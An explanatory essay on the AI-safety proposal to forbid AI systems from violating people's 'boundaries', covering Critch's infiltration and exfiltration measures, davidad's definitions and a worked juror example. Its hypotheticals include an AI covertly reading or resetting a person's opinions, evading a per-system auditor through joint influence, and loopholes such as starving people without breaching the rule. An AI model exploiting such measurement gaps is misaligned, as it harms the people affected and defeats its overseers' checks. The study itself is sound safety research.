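# What counts as violating a person's boundary: influence coming in, information going out, or correlation

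## The proposal to make AI safe by protecting people's boundaries

AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it soon runs into the problem that nobody knows how to write down what people value in a form precise enough to constrain a machine. One family of proposals tries to avoid this problem by forbidding AI systems to violate people's boundaries, rather than teaching them everything people want. A boundary, which some authors call a "membrane", is the part of the world through which a living thing and its surroundings affect each other. A person's skin and senses are part of the boundary, and their thoughts are inside it.

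The idea took its present shape in 2022, in a series of posts by the AI researcher Andrew Critch on the discussion forum LessWrong. Chris Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) repeats Critch's examples of boundaries: a cell membrane, skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a computer network, and a national border. Critch uses the word to mean a causal separation, which an outsider could find by looking at what influences what. He does not mean an arbitrary constraint or a social norm, such as a rule someone announces when "setting boundaries" with a difficult relative.

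### Harm as a forced crossing

The motive for this proposal is a hypothesis about harm. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Lakin, 2023) stated a strong version of it, that most active harm from AI, and perhaps all of it, forcefully violates the causal separation between humans and their environment. Murder violates a physical boundary, and mind control violates an informational one by putting thoughts or decisions into a person without going through that person's own judgement. Lakin later removed the passage from the post, noting that this was not the only way to use boundaries, and the claim about most or all harm is speculative. It is appealing because killing and mind control have little in common physically, and a single description that covers both would be useful.

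Critch treats boundaries as "more fundamental than preferences", which is his reason for not simply telling an AI system to respect people's preferences. Lakin, who quotes him in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, illustrates the point with a bacterium. Respecting a bacterium's boundary means leaving its membrane intact, which requires no theory of what bacteria want. Observers with different values could agree on whether the membrane had burst.

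Preferences are much harder to observe than boundaries, because others mostly have to infer them from behaviour. They also change, and the easiest way for an AI system to satisfy them might be to change them. Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), lists the plasticity of preferences among eight open problems that he hopes a theory of boundaries will help with. He also speculates that living systems of almost any kind, once they form colonies, tend to develop protocols for respecting boundaries, because very different creatures can share the concepts of causation and information. He suspects that this could be made into a theorem.

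The contrast with preferences is limited, because preferences are also facts about the world, and a computer program's preferences may be visible in its source code. The contrast mostly holds for humans, who are the case that matters to the proposal. Critch also cites a precedent, the Belmont Report, which is the American statement of ethics for research on human subjects and has respect for autonomy as one of its principles. He reads it as a code for how science, a highly intelligent non-human institution, should treat people.

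### What davidad wants from boundaries

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, found a specific use for the idea. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he sketched a plan for getting through the period when newly powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, without first solving the whole problem of human values. The plan separates three activities that current systems often combine.

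People and AI services would first build a world-model, a formal description that predicts what would happen if an AI system followed a given plan. Humans would have to be able to read and review it, as they review computer code. Other AI services, the "elicitors", would help people express what they want in the language of the model. Next, a planning system would search for a policy that does well in the model, while a verified simulator gave it pessimistic predictions. The model includes a range of probability distributions to allow for ignorance, and a proof about the policy has to hold across the range. A policy would act in the real world only after this checking and a review by the people concerned.

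Boundaries supply the content of the safety requirement. davidad's "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" (deontic means having to do with duties and prohibitions) is that there exists a list of features of predicted world histories, understandable to humans, such that humanity very probably survives if all the features stay near zero. The hypothesis also includes the claim that keeping them there is feasible with technology within scientific reach. Each feature's value is zero or negative, so a plan can be penalized but not rewarded. The list would be stronger than "don't kill everyone" and much weaker than all the principles that humanity would endorse on ideal reflection. davidad wrote that Critch's and Scott Garrabrant's work on boundaries was the main reason for his optimism that such a list exists.

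davidad has described his aim as formalising injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, more ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. Lakin's *«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare bones morality* (2023) collects his earlier statements, among them a proposal for a "night watchman", an AI system that guarantees everyone's basic security and does nothing else. Its score would be the minimum across all citizens, where a citizen scores lower the more badly someone has violated their boundaries and the further they fall short of basic natural resources. Because the worst-off citizen sets the score, a great many untouched citizens could not make up for one whose mind an AI system had taken over, as they could with a sum or an average. Lakin endorses the general hope but disagrees with this way of implementing it.

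Such a rule deliberately leaves a lot out. Lakin's post relays an example from an exposition of davidad's plan, in which the rule would cover deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not deaths from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary and a cure would have to cross it. davidad also specifies that in an initial period, while the AI system builds infrastructure on a planetary scale, only the difference that its own actions make to the features would count, so it would not be responsible for every violation on Earth. Lakin's *Safety first* explains this narrow scope by arguing that safety requires only that actively harmful outcomes do not occur, which is hopefully easier than full alignment with human values.

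davidad now marks the 2022 post as largely outdated by the thesis of Safeguarded AI, a programme he went on to direct at ARIA, a British government research agency. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA explained that frontier AI had advanced too fast for the original route, and that the programme would broaden its mathematical toolkit and stop investing in specialised AI systems to use it. ARIA reported in April 2026 that davidad had handed the programme over to Nora Ammann. The concept of a boundary still has to meet the 2022 plan's requirement, because in any scheme that relies on proof, a checker can only check a feature that someone has written down as a function of a predicted history.

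### An empty rule

Nobody can write that function down before deciding what a violation is. Until then, "violate no one's boundary" is too vague to settle most of the cases where one would want it to.

A reader of Lakin's post on safety asked whether it pierces someone's boundary to distract them by speaking, to destroy all their food sources without touching their body, to encase their house in concrete while they are in it, or to show them an advertisement and then offer a bad trade that they will now accept. davidad replied by defining piercing a boundary as counterfactually making the boundary model of a person a worse predictor, then went through the cases one at a time. He needed a technical definition because the word "boundary" alone had not settled them.

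Another comment in the same discussion uses the example of a virus entering a cell. Many viruses do not break through the cell's membrane. The cell lets them in, as it does nutrients. If the virus violates the cell's boundary and the nutrients do not, the difference needs an explanation. The natural explanation is that the cell would not have wanted the virus, but this relies on the cell's preferences, which the proposal was meant to do without.

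A sceptic in the thread concluded that no reasonably precise definition of a membrane can be useful and also come anywhere close to guaranteeing safety. If the membrane is drawn tightly, it is easy to describe ways to torture or destroy the person without piercing it. If it includes the person's entire state, people pierce each other's membranes constantly, and a theory of implied consent has to determine which piercings are acceptable. The sceptic gave no proof, and another commenter objected to so sweeping a claim, but the dilemma is a good test for any particular definition.

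Suppose an AI system reads everything a person has published and builds a model that predicts their choices well, but never sends them a message or changes anything in their life. If violating a boundary means changing the person, the system has committed no violation, but it may have committed a grave one if knowing what goes on inside the person counts. An engineer who writes boundary protection into a safety requirement has to specify which definition applies, because an AI system that satisfies one might badly fail the other.

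### The world in four parts

Critch's formal work does not remove the ambiguity, but it gives the parties exact terms in which to disagree.

Critch begins with the entire state of the world at a given time, which he calls W. The world develops as a Markov chain, a process in which the past affects the future only through the present. Snakes and ladders is a Markov chain because the odds for the next position depend only on where the counters are now. Critch knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, and does not think that either would make the concept useless.

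He then splits W, for any chosen living system, into four parts. For a person they look like this:

- the inside, V (for "viscera", Critch's word), such as thoughts and memories;
- the active boundary, A, which the inside mainly controls and which one can read as the person's actions, such as speech and movement;
- the passive boundary, P, which the environment mainly controls and which one can read as perceptions, such as the light falling on the retina;
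- the environment, E, which is everything else, including any AI system.

The four parts cover the whole world without counting anything twice, though they need not be separate regions of space. The definitions include the word "mainly" because some things, such as a hand, both act and feel. Critch has suggested dividing the credit for each feature of the boundary with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors. Garrabrant doubted that the resulting categories would be natural, and pointed out that some features may seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither.

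From one time step to the next, each part could in principle directly influence each of the four, itself included. That makes sixteen possible arrows in a causal diagram of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, where an arrow stands for direct influence. Critch's picture has twelve of them. A prime marks the next time step:

| Influence from | on V′ | on A′ | on P′ | on E′ |
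|---|---|---|---|---|
| V (inside) | yes | yes | **no** | **no** |
| A (actions) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| P (perceptions) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| E (environment) | **no** | **no** | yes | yes |

The four missing arrows define the boundary. The environment does not act directly on thoughts or actions, and thoughts do not act directly on the environment or on what the senses receive. Influence still crosses the boundary, but indirectly, through the senses or actions. Switching on a lamp changes the light at a person's eye, which changes what the person thinks only at a later step. Lakin's example of outward influence is speech, where other people do not read the person's mind but hear the words the person speaks.

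### From missing arrows to numbers

No real boundary is perfect. Lakin mentions viruses in the air, which affect people in ways they cannot control, and brain waves, which spread into the surroundings whether or not the person wants them to. So Critch uses a few ideas from probability theory to measure how close the four arrows are to being absent.

Screening off is the simplest of them. Traffic tends to be slow on days when many people carry umbrellas. Umbrellas do not slow cars down, and if you already know how hard it is raining, counting umbrellas does not improve a traffic forecast. The rain screens off the umbrellas from the traffic, which means that umbrellas and traffic are statistically independent when the amount of rain is held fixed.

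A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, leaves nothing more to learn about one side of it by observing the other. For example, if a woman works alone in a windowless room and deals with her colleagues only by email, her mailbox is a Markov blanket between her and them. An investigator who has read the whole mailbox learns nothing more about her thoughts from finding out what her colleagues did that day, or about her colleagues from finding out what she thought. Like Critch's boundary, the mailbox divides into messages received and messages sent. The example assumes that nothing else influences both her and her colleagues. If they had all read the same newspaper at breakfast, her thoughts and theirs might match in ways that the emails don't explain.

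Conditional mutual information, written Mut(X; Y | Z), measures how far Z falls short of screening off X from Y. It is the average number of bits that an observer who already knows Z learns about X from Y, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. It is zero exactly when Z screens off X from Y. Suppose a train leaves from platform 1 or platform 2 with equal chance, and a loudspeaker always announces the right one. A traveller with no other source learns one bit from the announcement. A traveller who has already seen the platform on a departure board learns nothing from it. If the board works on half of all days and is blank on the others, a traveller who checks it first learns half a bit from the announcement on average.

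Critch defines his two measures with this quantity. Infiltration is

Infil = Agg over t of Mut((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

and exfiltration is its mirror image:

Exfil = Agg over t of Mut((P′, E′); V | A, P, E)

Infiltration at a given time step measures how much better, in bits, an observer could predict what a person thinks and does next by also knowing the state of the rest of the world. The observer already knows everything about the person's inside, actions and perceptions at that moment. Ordinary sights and sounds add nothing, because they are part of the person's perceptions. A magnetic coil that stimulated the person's neurons directly, bypassing the senses, would add to infiltration, as long as the person's perceptions didn't fully reveal what the coil was doing. Exfiltration measures how much knowing the person's thoughts would improve a prediction of the surroundings and of what the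 senses receive next, for an observer who already knows everything except the person's inside. A scanner that picked up thoughts from across the room would add to exfiltration, but speech would not, because the observer already knows the person's actions.

"Agg" stands for a way of combining the time steps into one number. Critch mentions an average, an average that discounts later times, and a maximum, but does not choose between them. The choice would matter for a safety rule. If an AI system rewrote someone's decision in a single second, the change would show up in a maximum but barely in an average over their lifetime. Both measures also depend on a probability distribution over world histories, so they describe how well a boundary holds in the situations that the distribution makes likely. If the coil is never switched on in any of those histories, it adds nothing to infiltration, even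 though it is beside the person's head.

When both measures are zero, the boundary is perfect. In practice it is what Critch calls an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is approximate because it leaks, and directed because it has one channel inward, P, and another outward, A. Infiltration is zero exactly when some decision rule that takes only V, A and P as inputs gives the correct probabilities for what the person thinks and does next. This is a minimal but precise version of autonomy, in which the world can affect people's decisions only through what they perceive.

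The formulas, however, contain no arrows. An arrow describes the effect of an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside the system instead of observing its value. Hearing a smoke alarm is evidence of smoke, but setting off the alarm with its test button neither provides evidence of smoke nor causes any. Smoke influences the alarm and not the reverse, yet the mutual information between them is the same in both directions. Critch draws his boundary with arrows but measures it in bits of information. In many systems the two agree. Where they disagree, someone has to decide whether a violation should be defined by causal influence or by mutual information.

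Not every crossing is a violation. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Material crosses both boundaries, but if Alex opens up in a way that leaves Bailey's decision rule running, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, then on Critch's view there is no violation. Infiltration counts crossings whether or not they were forced. Whether a crossing was forced depends on whether it followed the decision rule of the one whose boundary it crossed.

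A rule against boundary violations also has to specify which crossings it covers. One answer is influence coming in, so that an AI system violates a person's boundary when it changes their inner states by a route that bypasses or breaks their ordinary perception. A second answer adds information going out, so that a system also violates the boundary when it extracts what a person has not expressed, even if it changes nothing in them. The last answer is correlation, meaning any statistical dependence between inside and outside that the boundary does not screen off, however it arose. This is close to Garrabrant's view of a boundary as whatever screens off the inside from the environment.

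## How influence, leakage and correlation come apart in a small worked example

The three answers give different results even for a person whose inner state is a single bit. Suppose a juror's inner state, V, is 1 if she leans toward convicting and 0 if she leans toward acquitting, with both values equally likely. V′ is her leaning one time step later. An AI system in her environment has one bit of memory, E. Her actions and perceptions stay constant unless a case mentions them, so they drop out of the formulas. Some cases also use a magnetic coil that can set her leaning directly, without her sensing anything.

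### Three quantities to compare

Plain mutual information, Mut(V′; E), is the number of bits an observer learns about the juror's next leaning from the AI system's memory alone. It counts every statistical dependence between the two, whatever its cause.

Critch's two measures simplify in this example because so much stays constant. Over one step, infiltration is Mut(V′; E | V) and exfiltration is Mut(E′; V | A, E).

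The last quantity comes from an imaginary experiment. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare the problem with tracing water through a river system. Hydrologists add a dye that the river doesn't normally contain, so any dye they find downstream must have come from the place where they put it in. The counterpart for information is an intervention, which cuts a variable off from its usual causes. In the juror's case their measure is

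Flow(E → V′) = Σₑ p(e) Σᵥ′ p(v′ | do e) log₂ [ p(v′ | do e) / p\*(v′) ]

Here "do e" means that an experimenter has set E to the value e, p(e) is how often E has that value when left alone, and p\*(v′) is the average of p(v′ | do e) weighted by p(e). The result is the mutual information that E and V′ would have if the experimenter set E by random draws from p(e). It is 0 if setting E makes no difference to the juror and 1 bit if her leaning always follows the setting. The experimenter can also set other variables to fixed values at the same time, which Ay and Polani call "imposing" them.

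### Six cases

Suppose somebody outside the jury room tosses a fair coin. The result decides which way a coil pushes the juror, and it also goes into the AI system's memory. E and V′ now always match, so an observer who reads the memory learns the whole bit. The coil overrides the juror's earlier leaning, so that leaning doesn't help predict the later one, and Mut(V′; E | V) is also 1 bit. But the AI system has no connection to the coil, so overwriting its memory wouldn't change the juror's leaning, and the flow is 0.

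This calculation leaves out the coin, but in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* the environment must also include the coil's setting. When both are included, infiltration is still 1 bit, which is correct because something in the environment has changed the juror without passing through her senses. It would be a mistake to blame the AI system, because its memory adds no information about the juror once an observer knows the result of the toss. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* describes the general remedy, which is to adjust for a suitable third variable. An analyst who has observed such a variable can work out the effect of an intervention without performing it. A monitor in a real courtroom, though, would have only a partial list of variables, which might not include the coin.

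In the second case, the AI system copies the juror's leaning into its memory at every step, while a coil sets her leaning to whatever the memory held before the step. If the two bits are equal at the start, they stay equal. Plain mutual information is 1 bit, but an observer who knows V already knows E, so Mut(V′; E | V) is 0. Exfiltration is also 0, because anyone who knows the AI system's memory learns nothing more about its next state from her leaning. By both of Critch's measures the juror has a perfect boundary, even though the AI system reads and resets her leaning at every step. But an experimenter who flipped the memory bit would flip her leaning a step later, so the flow is 1 bit.

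In the third case, the AI system only listens to the juror and records her remarks, A, which match her real leaning 90 per cent of the time. Before a remark, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about how she leans. Afterwards, 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.469 bits remain, so the record carries 0.531 bits about her mind. The remark removes only about half of the uncertainty, even though it is right nine times in ten, because the listener never knows which remarks are wrong. Exfiltration is 0 because the record contains nothing that her remark did not, and editing the record has no effect on her.

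Zero exfiltration doesn't limit how much the AI system can learn about the juror. If she makes three remarks with independent errors, a record of all three carries 0.86 bits about her leaning, while exfiltration stays at 0. With enough remarks, the total approaches the full bit. This doesn't settle whether predicting her leaning wrongs her.

In the covert scan, the fourth case, the AI system records V itself, so the record contains the whole bit. Her remark had already revealed 0.531 bits of V, and an observer who heard it learns the remaining 0.469 bits from the record, which is the exfiltration. If she were perfectly candid, so that A always equalled V, exfiltration would fall to 0 even though the scanner still read her mind directly. Someone who cares about secrets may find this acceptable, since she would have none left, but someone who objects to the scanner itself will not. In either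 version, nothing in her changes and, as before, editing the record has no effect on her.

The fifth case is clear tampering. The AI system tosses its own fair coin, stores the result in E and drives the coil with it, so V′ equals E whatever she thought before. Plain mutual information, infiltration and the flow are each 1 bit.

In the last case, the AI system tosses the same coin but tells her the result through an earpiece, as a recommendation that she always follows. The bit reaches her senses, P′, first and her leaning, V″, one step later. Infiltration is 0 at both steps, as it is for anything that arrives through the senses. Setting E still determines her final leaning, and the flow from E to V″ is 1 bit, as it was with the coil.

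| Case | Plain mutual information | Critch's measure | Effect on the juror of setting the AI system's bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause, coin left out | 1 | 1 (infiltration) | 0 |
| Mirror | 1 | 0 (infiltration) | 1 |
| Prediction from behaviour | 0.531 | 0 (exfiltration) | 0 |
| Covert scan | 1 | 0.469 (exfiltration) | 0 |
| Tampering | 1 | 1 (infiltration) | 1 |
| Message | 1 | 0 (infiltration) | 1 |

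All figures are in bits. Plain mutual information is measured between the AI system's bit and the juror's later leaning, except in the prediction and scan cases, where it is measured between the system's record and her leaning at the time. It is positive in every row, so a rule against any correlation would forbid using the coil, listening to her and giving her advice.

The tampering and message rows differ only in Critch's measure, because infiltration depends on the route and not on how much of her leaning the AI system determines. An interventional measure can also be made sensitive to the route. If the experimenter sets E while holding P′ fixed, the flow in the message case drops from 1 bit to 0, while the flow through the coil stays at 1. Ay and Polani give a similar example in which one bit travels directly and another travels through an intermediate node. The total flow counts both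 bits, but if the experimenter also sets the intermediate node, only the direct bit counts. An AI system that advised the juror on the verdict and used a coil on her opinion of the sentence would have a total flow of 2 bits, 1 of which bypassed her senses.

### What positive infiltration proves

A positive value of infiltration is good evidence under two conditions. The variables must describe the full state of the world, and the "noise", meaning whatever is random in the juror's next state, must be independent of everything in the present state.

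If nothing in the environment directly influences V′ or A′, they depend only on V, A, P and the noise. An observer who knows V, A and P is then uncertain only about the noise, and E contains no information about the noise. E therefore can't improve predictions of V′ and A′, and infiltration is 0. So if infiltration is positive, something in the environment directly influences the juror's thoughts or actions. The shared-cause case seemed to be an exception only because the description left out the coin. The coin then counted as part of the noise, and the AI system's memory contained information about it.

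Zero infiltration does not imply an absence of control, because the mirror has zero infiltration and total control. Ay and Polani give a version in which two nodes start from opposite values and copy each other's state at each step, so both alternate between 0 and 1. An onlooker would see the same sequence if the nodes were unconnected and each inverted its own state. The flow is 1 bit in the first system and 0 in the second, but any quantity calculated from the observed sequence must be the same for both.

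The juror's mirror has a similar counterpart, in which the coil is unplugged and her leaning persists by itself. In one mechanism between these two, the coil works only while the AI system's bit agrees with her, and a disagreement, which never actually occurs, would leave her leaning to chance. Another of Ay and Polani's examples has this structure, with a flow of about 0.31 bits. All three mechanisms produce identical records of the juror and the AI system, however long they run.

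The coil affects the juror even while it merely repeats what she thinks. With the coil plugged in, she leans as she does only because the AI system keeps her there. If she had been about to change her mind, the coil would have overwritten the change.

Ay and Polani also prove a result connecting the two kinds of independence. If a third variable screens off two variables from each other under every mechanism that fits the causal diagram, then intervening on one of the two won't affect the other while the experimenter holds the third fixed. The result doesn't cover the mirror, because the mirror's zero comes from a coincidence of values and not from a missing arrow. Critch's formulas would match his diagram if they required infiltration to be zero under every mechanism that fits it, but they measure infiltration in only one system.

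### Why infiltration shrinks as the AI system gets to know the juror

The measure still fails when the mirror is slightly imperfect, as it would be in any real AI system. Suppose the AI system's bit matches the juror's present leaning with some probability, and the coil copies that bit into her next leaning. Infiltration is 1 bit if the match is no better than chance, 0.469 bits if it is 90 per cent accurate, and 0.081 bits if it is 99 per cent accurate. The coil does exactly the same thing to her in each case. The only difference is how well an observer who knows her present leaning can guess what the coil will do.

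In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) explain the gap with a measure they introduce. They define the strength of an arrow in a causal diagram by cutting it like a wire and feeding the open end random values, drawn independently of everything else but with the same overall frequencies as before. For the juror, this means unplugging the coil from the AI system's memory and driving it with a coin of the same bias. The arrow's strength is the average extra surprise, in bits, of an observer who expects the cut system but watches the intact one, compared with an observer who has the right expectations. This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

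In the mirror, an observer who believes that a coin drives the coil gives each value of V′ a probability of one half, whatever V is. In fact V′ always equals V, so the observer gives a probability of one half to an outcome that is certain. This is a gap of 1 bit at every step, so the arrow from E to V′ has a strength of 1 bit. The strength is also 1 bit in the versions with errors.

Their general result, written for the juror, is

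Strength(E → V′) = Mut(V′; E | V) + D

where D is the divergence between the true dependence of V′ on V and the dependence that remains after the cut. D is never negative, so conditional mutual information never overstates the strength of an arrow and often understates it. D vanishes when E and V are independent, as they are in the tampering case, where the AI system uses its own coin. Infiltration is therefore accurate for a clumsy intruder whose actions have nothing to do with the person. It becomes less accurate as the AI system's state comes to depend on the juror's, which is how one would expect an AI system with a good model of her to behave. Someone who used infiltration as a safety measure would get the lowest readings from the best-informed systems.

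The same paper analyses a noisy version of Ay and Polani's exchange, in which each copy has a small probability of error. With an error rate of 1 per cent, its formulas give a strength of about 0.92 bits, while transfer entropy, an older measure that holds the receiver's past fixed, is about 0.06 bits. As errors become rarer, the strength approaches 1 bit and transfer entropy approaches 0. Janzing and colleagues regard the errorless example as "somewhat unfair", because no amount of observation could distinguish it from a system without interaction. With even a little noise, observations reveal the causal structure, but transfer entropy is still far too low.

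### Transfer entropy and bits that belong to no single cause

Infiltration is closely related to transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000 to measure how much one process affects another over time. Transfer entropy is the information that the past of X gives about the present of Y to an observer who already knows the past of Y. In infiltration, X is the environment and Y is the juror's thoughts and actions. Infiltration uses only one past step, and it conditions on her perceptions as well. Criticisms of transfer entropy that depend on conditioning therefore also apply to infiltration.

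In the best-known of these criticisms, *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) argue that transfer entropy can overestimate the flow of information and underestimate influence. They count information now in Y as flow from X only if its cause lies solely in X's past. Their examples use the "exclusive or", which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they agree.

Let V′ be the exclusive or of V and E, where E, the AI system's bit, is fair and independent of V. When E is 1, the coil reverses the juror's leaning, and when E is 0, the coil leaves it unchanged. Plain mutual information between E and V′ is 0, since half of all jurors end up on each side whatever E is. But for an observer who knows V, E determines V′, so infiltration is 1 bit. James and colleagues object to assigning that bit to X in their version, because it comes from both inputs together, and an observer who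 learned them in the opposite order would credit it to Y's own past.

This criticism is convincing against a measure of flow, but weaker against a measure of boundary violation. A machine that reverses people's opinions is tampering with them, even though the result also depends on what they thought before. Infiltration counts the reversal in full, whereas a rule based only on plain correlation between the AI system and the juror would miss it entirely.

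In their second, more worrying example, two AI systems each have an independent fair bit, and a coil sets the juror's next leaning to the exclusive or of the two. An observer who knows how she leans now learns nothing about her next leaning from either bit alone, but can work it out from both. Critch's infiltration includes the whole environment, so it would be 1 bit. An auditor who computed it for one AI system at a time would find 0 for each and might clear them both. If the auditor instead treated the other system's bit as known, the result would be 1 bit for each system, which counts the same bit twice.

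James and colleagues trace both problems to conditioning. Some of the information that V and E together provide about V′ is redundant, because either one would supply it. Some is unique to one of them, and the rest is synergistic, available only from the two in combination. Conditioning on V removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part to what is unique to E. Infiltration is therefore 0 in the mirror, where all the information is redundant, and 1 bit in the reversal, where all of it is synergistic. They note that researchers have no generally accepted way to measure the unique part.

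Intrinsic transfer entropy, a later measure that Ryan James proposed with two colleagues, is meant to exclude synergy. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) applies it alongside ordinary transfer entropy and treats any difference between the two as a sign of synergy. This correction would make the measure worse at detecting boundary violations, because it would reduce the reading for the opinion-reversing coil to 0 and leave the reading for the mirror at 0.

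### Limits of measuring by intervention

For detecting influence on the juror, an interventional measure does better in the first two cases than mutual information, conditional or not. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, recommend keeping both kinds of measure, with interventional flow as the main tool for describing a system's causal structure and transfer entropy for describing the computation that emerges from it. They also identify circumstances in which transfer entropy is the best available way to infer a causal effect.

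The interventional measures also give different results from one another. Ay and Polani's flow depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. In the opinion-reversing case, setting E while leaving V alone gives a flow of 0, because the juror is equally likely to end up on either side. Holding V fixed gives 1 bit. But in a slightly different mirror, where the AI system copies the juror's leaning within the same time step, fixing V also fixes E. Nothing is left to vary, so the flow is 0 although the coil is still in control. Janzing and colleagues raise this objection with an example of the same form, and this is why they cut the arrow instead of setting the variables around it. James and colleagues conjecture that Ay and Polani's measure also fails to separate the effects of single causes from those of joint causes.

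Cutting arrows one at a time can also miss influence. Suppose three coils each copy the AI system's bit and the juror's leaning follows the majority. Cutting any one of the three arrows into her leaning changes nothing, because the other two coils still form a majority, so each arrow has a strength of 0. Cutting all three together gives a strength of 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues use this example, as an error-correcting code, to show that one has to measure sets of arrows as well as single ones. They add that the right measure may depend heavily on its purpose.

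Neither measure detects the influence of an AI system that never varies. If E is always 0 and the coil always makes the juror acquit, infiltration, the flow and the strength of the arrow are all 0, because all three use the frequencies with which E actually takes its values, and E has no variation for anything to depend on. Janzing and colleagues discuss an alternative, channel capacity, which is the largest mutual information that any choice of input frequencies could produce. For the coil it is 1 bit. They prefer the ordinary frequencies because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from data, and they describe capacity as a measure of potential rather than factual influence. But a machine that always makes a juror acquit has factually influenced her, so the ordinary frequencies are a poor choice in her case. Choosing which histories a safety rule should average over is a separate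 problem.

Calculating any of these alternatives to infiltration requires knowing what the juror would do in situations that may never arise. Janzing and colleagues assume that these responses are well defined, and acknowledge that observation can't reveal them even to someone who has the correct causal diagram. An auditor of the perfect mirror would have to either inspect the wiring, or change the AI system's bit and watch the juror.

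## The view that a violation is influence coming in

Lakin gives the simplest statement of the view that a violation is influence coming in. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines boundary violations as "infiltration across human Markov blankets". In a footnote, Lakin equates keeping exfiltration, or information leaking out, low with privacy and the absence of mind-reading. Lakin knows that people object to leaks, and writes in the same post that someone who thought others could nearly predict them would probably take evasive manoeuvres. However, Lakin uses the word "violation" only for infiltration.

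Taken literally, this definition has every fault that infiltration has as a measure. For example, it gives a value of zero in the mirror case, in which an AI system copies a juror's leaning and continually resets it.

### davidad's definition, part by part

davidad's definition is more elaborate. To pierce a boundary, he writes, is to counterfactually cause a rise in the prediction error of the abstract model that represents the boundary. He measures the rise against the best model that divides the world into the same parts but allows any causal dependence across the boundary.

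The definition uses two models. A detailed physical model predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, and a simplified causal model represents a person, with no arrows that bypass the boundary. For davidad, a boundary divides the simplified model and is not a surface in space, so he sees no fundamental difference between a sound and a touch. The simplified model allows both, as long as they arrive by the usual flow of information through the senses.

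"Counterfactually" means comparing what happens if the AI system acts with what would have happened otherwise. If a juror has a stroke during the trial, the simplified model will predict her behavior badly whatever the AI system does, so the system has not pierced her boundary.

davidad doesn't specify a unit for prediction error, but bits of surprise will do. An outcome to which a model gave probability p adds log₂(1/p) bits to its error, so a certainty that comes true adds nothing and a coin toss adds 1 bit.

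The comparison with a second model is necessary because some people are hard to predict even when nobody interferes with them. A juror who decides on a whim gives any model a large error. The second model may include arrows that cross the boundary, but these don't help with whims, so it does no better than the first. If it does do better, the boundary model has left out something that affects her. One way to write the definition is:

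Gap = Error(boundary model) − Error(best model with crossing arrows)

Piercing = Gap if the AI system acts − Gap if it does not

This is a reading of davidad's sentence, since he gave no formula. Suppose the juror normally changes her mind at one step in ten, and the boundary model includes this. If nobody interferes, both models have an average error of 0.469 bits, so the gap is 0. Now an AI system drives the magnetic coil with its own coin. The juror changes her mind half the time, but the boundary model still assigns this a one-in-ten chance, so its average error rises to 1.74 bits. The second model includes the arrow from the coin to the juror, so its error is 0 and the gap is 1.74 bits.

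In the mirror case, the AI system keeps resetting the juror to her present leaning, so she never changes her mind. By davidad's definition the AI system has pierced her boundary, although infiltration is 0, because the gap between the boundary model's error and that of the best available model has risen from 0 to 0.152 bits. Both errors fall because she is easier to predict, but the boundary model's falls from 0.469 to 0.152 bits, while the best available model's falls further, to 0. An engineer who looked only at the boundary model's error might conclude that the AI system had strengthened her boundary.

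This result depends on a fixed boundary model. If an engineer refitted the model to the juror's behaviour under the mirror, the gap would close again. With a fixed model, the gap on the inward side is infiltration plus a second term, which measures how far the person's responses differ from the model's predictions. In the coin case the two terms are 1 bit and 0.74 bits. davidad writes of "typical" human abilities and of the "operating conditions" of a boundary, which suggests he has a fixed model in mind. If so, his definition is broader than Lakin's, because it can include something that arrives through the senses if the person responds to it abnormally.

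### Seven verdicts

In the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, davidad applied his definition to seven cases that a reader had raised.

| Case | Does it pierce the boundary? | davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Speech uses the usual flow of information through the senses |
| Destroying all their food sources without touching them | Almost surely not | Separate, constructive goals have to cover this |
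| Withholding a cure while they are dying | Definitely not | Omitting a beneficial action is not a counterfactual impact |
| Enclosing their house in concrete while they are inside | Probably | Typical people can move between nearby streets by walking |
| Giving them, free, food they would have bought | Probably not | They keep the usual control over whether to accept |
| Offering a bad trade that they will accept because of an advertisement they just saw | Definitely not | The trader exploits a tendency without having corrupted it |
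| Showing them the advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the effect is within the range of typical human interactions |

Speech or any other sound does pierce the boundary, however, if it causes damage, which davidad explains as changes inside the person that one can't model well as mental states. Examples would include a noise that set off a seizure and certain "superstimuli", which fall outside the conditions under which the senses normally work.

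The verdict on food is the most alarming, because an AI system could starve everyone on Earth without breaking the rule. davidad accepts this, and says that a safety specification must also include a few constructive goals, such as clean water, sustenance and a hospitable atmosphere. The verdict on the cure depends on taking inaction as the baseline. Another commenter asked whether davidad was sure of that verdict even if the disease was about to violate the boundary and the cure would prevent it. This makes no difference if inaction is the baseline, because the disease would get in without any help from the AI system.

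It is hard to see why the concrete should count as a violation when starvation doesn't, since neither touches the person. davidad counts the concrete because people can normally walk to the next street, but they can also normally find something to eat. The verdicts depend on which of these abilities, if any, an engineer builds into the model of a typical person, so the definition is precise only once someone has chosen that model.

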